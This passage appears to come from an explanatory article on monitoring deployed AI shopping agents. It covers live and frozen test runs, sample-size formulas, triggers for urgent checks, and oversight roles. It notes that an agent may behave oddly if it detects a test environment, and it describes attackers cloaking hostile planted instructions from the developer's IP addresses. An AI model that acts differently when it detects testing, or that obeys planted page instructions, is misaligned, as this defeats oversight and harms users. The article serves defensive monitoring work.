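For the regular checks, the developer writes a fixed set of tasks and has the agent attempt them on live pages every month, while software outside the model blocks any payment, message or form submission. Each task needs a test of success that still works after ordinary changes to the page. "Put the £54 boots in the basket" stops working when the price changes, but "put black boots in size 8, under £60, in the basket" can last for years.

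In the same week, the agent attempts the same tasks on a frozen copy of the websites that the developer saved when it approved the agent. This test shows whether the agent itself has changed, which can happen without the developer's knowledge if the developer rents the model from another company. The copy's clock must be set to the date the developer saved it, or the agent may notice the mismatch and behave oddly.

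Let L₁ and L₂ be the failure rates on live pages at the start and now, and F₁ and F₂ the failure rates on the frozen copy. The part of the change that comes from the web is roughly:

**(L₂ − L₁) − (F₂ − F₁)**

If failures on the live web rise from 1.0% to 2.4% and failures on the frozen copy rise from 1.0% to 1.3%, the web accounts for about 1.1 points of the live increase and the agent for about 0.3. This estimate assumes that a change in the agent affects both sets of pages equally. That may not hold if, for example, an update makes the agent worse only at handling pop-ups that the copy doesn't contain.

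### How many runs it takes

Failures are rare, so a small test cannot tell a real rise from bad luck. To compare two periods with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs in each is about:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The constant 7.85 comes from giving the test a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (the power). For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs in each period.

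| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A developer can detect a sudden collapse with few runs, but detecting a doubling from a very low rate takes ten times as many runs as detecting a doubling from 1%. Measuring the web's share of the change with the four-part sum also takes more runs, because the frozen runs add their own chance variation. If frozen failures stay at 1%, the developer needs about 3,900 live runs and 3,900 frozen runs in each period. The developer needs fewer runs if they use the live result as the alarm and the frozen result only to explain it.

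A large starting measurement also saves money later, because after tens of thousands of initial runs, the developer needs only about 1,000 a month to detect the same rise to 2%. Comparing every month with that starting point also helps to catch gradual change. If failures rose from 1% to 2% over a year, each month would look much like the one before, and a developer who compared only neighbouring months would probably miss the rise.

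The formula assumes that runs fail independently, but on live pages they often don't. A failure rate of 1% in 2,300 runs is 23 failures, and 2% is 46. If 23 of the tasks use one shop and that shop redesigns its checkout, that alone could produce the whole increase. The developer should spread the tasks over many sites and, after an alarm, count how many sites the failures came from. Running 100 tasks 23 times each would give the required 2,300 runs but cover far too few different pages.

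Even a well-designed test has up to a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year of monthly comparisons at the 5% level when nothing has changed. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look and a second set of runs before anyone concludes that the safety argument has failed. Since the power is 80%, the test will also miss one in five real doublings in the month they happen.

### Events that should not wait for the next run

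Some changes are too dangerous to leave for a monthly test, and others would never show up in it.

| Trigger | How the developer might hear of it | What to check at once |
|---|---|---|
| A new type of attack | Security researchers, other developers | Put the attack and variations on it into frozen pages, and count harmful actions |
| A major event that contradicts the model's training | The news | Ask about the event and about an invented one, then run tasks that the event affects |
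| A redesign of a heavily used site | A jump in stopped or repeated actions there | Rerun that site's tasks, including the step that asks for approval |
| A serious incident with a similar agent | Press reports, a regulator | Recreate the incident with the developer's own agent |
| Expiry of the safety case, for example after three months | The calendar | Review the whole argument, including the task list |

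A rule that triggers a new check should also say what happens to the agent in the meantime. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its maker has dealt with a safety problem. For a shopping agent, switching off payments would usually be enough. Users could still compare prices while the developer ran the check, so they would lose much less than if the company shut the agent down.

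The developer should decide what a trigger will lead to before it occurs. Otherwise, when results are ambiguous, it will be tempted to read them hopefully to avoid an inconvenient pause.

### What the scheme would miss

Serious harm is much rarer than ordinary failure. By the 3/n rule, after 2,300 runs without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 770 runs. The monthly tasks will also meet very few planted instructions, so attacks need a separate test, to which the developer adds pages as researchers report new methods.

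An attacker can avoid the test by showing a clean page to visitors from the developer's known IP addresses and a hostile one to everyone else, so the developer should make some runs from ordinary home connections. The scheme also misses pages behind a login, such as a user's email, unless the developer creates test accounts, and those would contain only the messages someone chose to send them.

The task list itself goes out of date as products disappear, sites close, and users start asking for things nobody asked for a year earlier. Replacing tasks keeps the list close to real use, but replacing them all at once makes the old and new failure rates impossible to compare. Replacing a tenth each month and reporting results for the remaining tasks separately is a reasonable compromise. None of this helps detect an attack that no researcher has reported and that works on pages outside the list.

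### Who could run it

The developer is the obvious candidate to do the monthly runs because it can keep the model fixed, store the frozen copy and pay for a few thousand runs, a small number for a company with millions of users. But it has a commercial interest in reassuring results, and it chooses the tasks.

A deployer, such as a travel agency that uses someone else's agent, knows its own tasks much better than the developer does but may not make 2,300 bookings in a year. It would do better to watch the few sites it depends on, record every booking that staff have to correct, and send those records to the developer. It can also narrow what the agent may do as soon as something looks wrong, without waiting for statistics.

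Only the browser maker can see which pages agents visit, so only it can estimate the shares in the harm formula. For Atlas and Comet, the browser maker and the agent's developer are the same company. Where they are different companies, the browser maker would have to share data with the developer, but browsing logs are so private that it should pass on only totals, such as the number of visits to pages a classifier flagged.

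A regulator is too slow to rerun shopping tasks every month, but it has powers that no company has. The Commission's AI Office has already asked model providers how they carry out post-market monitoring, according to Soares. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told her that the office can run its own evaluations but needs more money and expertise. The office could ask companies for live and frozen results side by side. It could also require a written notice when a company reviews its safety argument and changes nothing, as COMAH does. When one company reports a new attack, the office could warn the others before the details become public, because attackers also read security reports.
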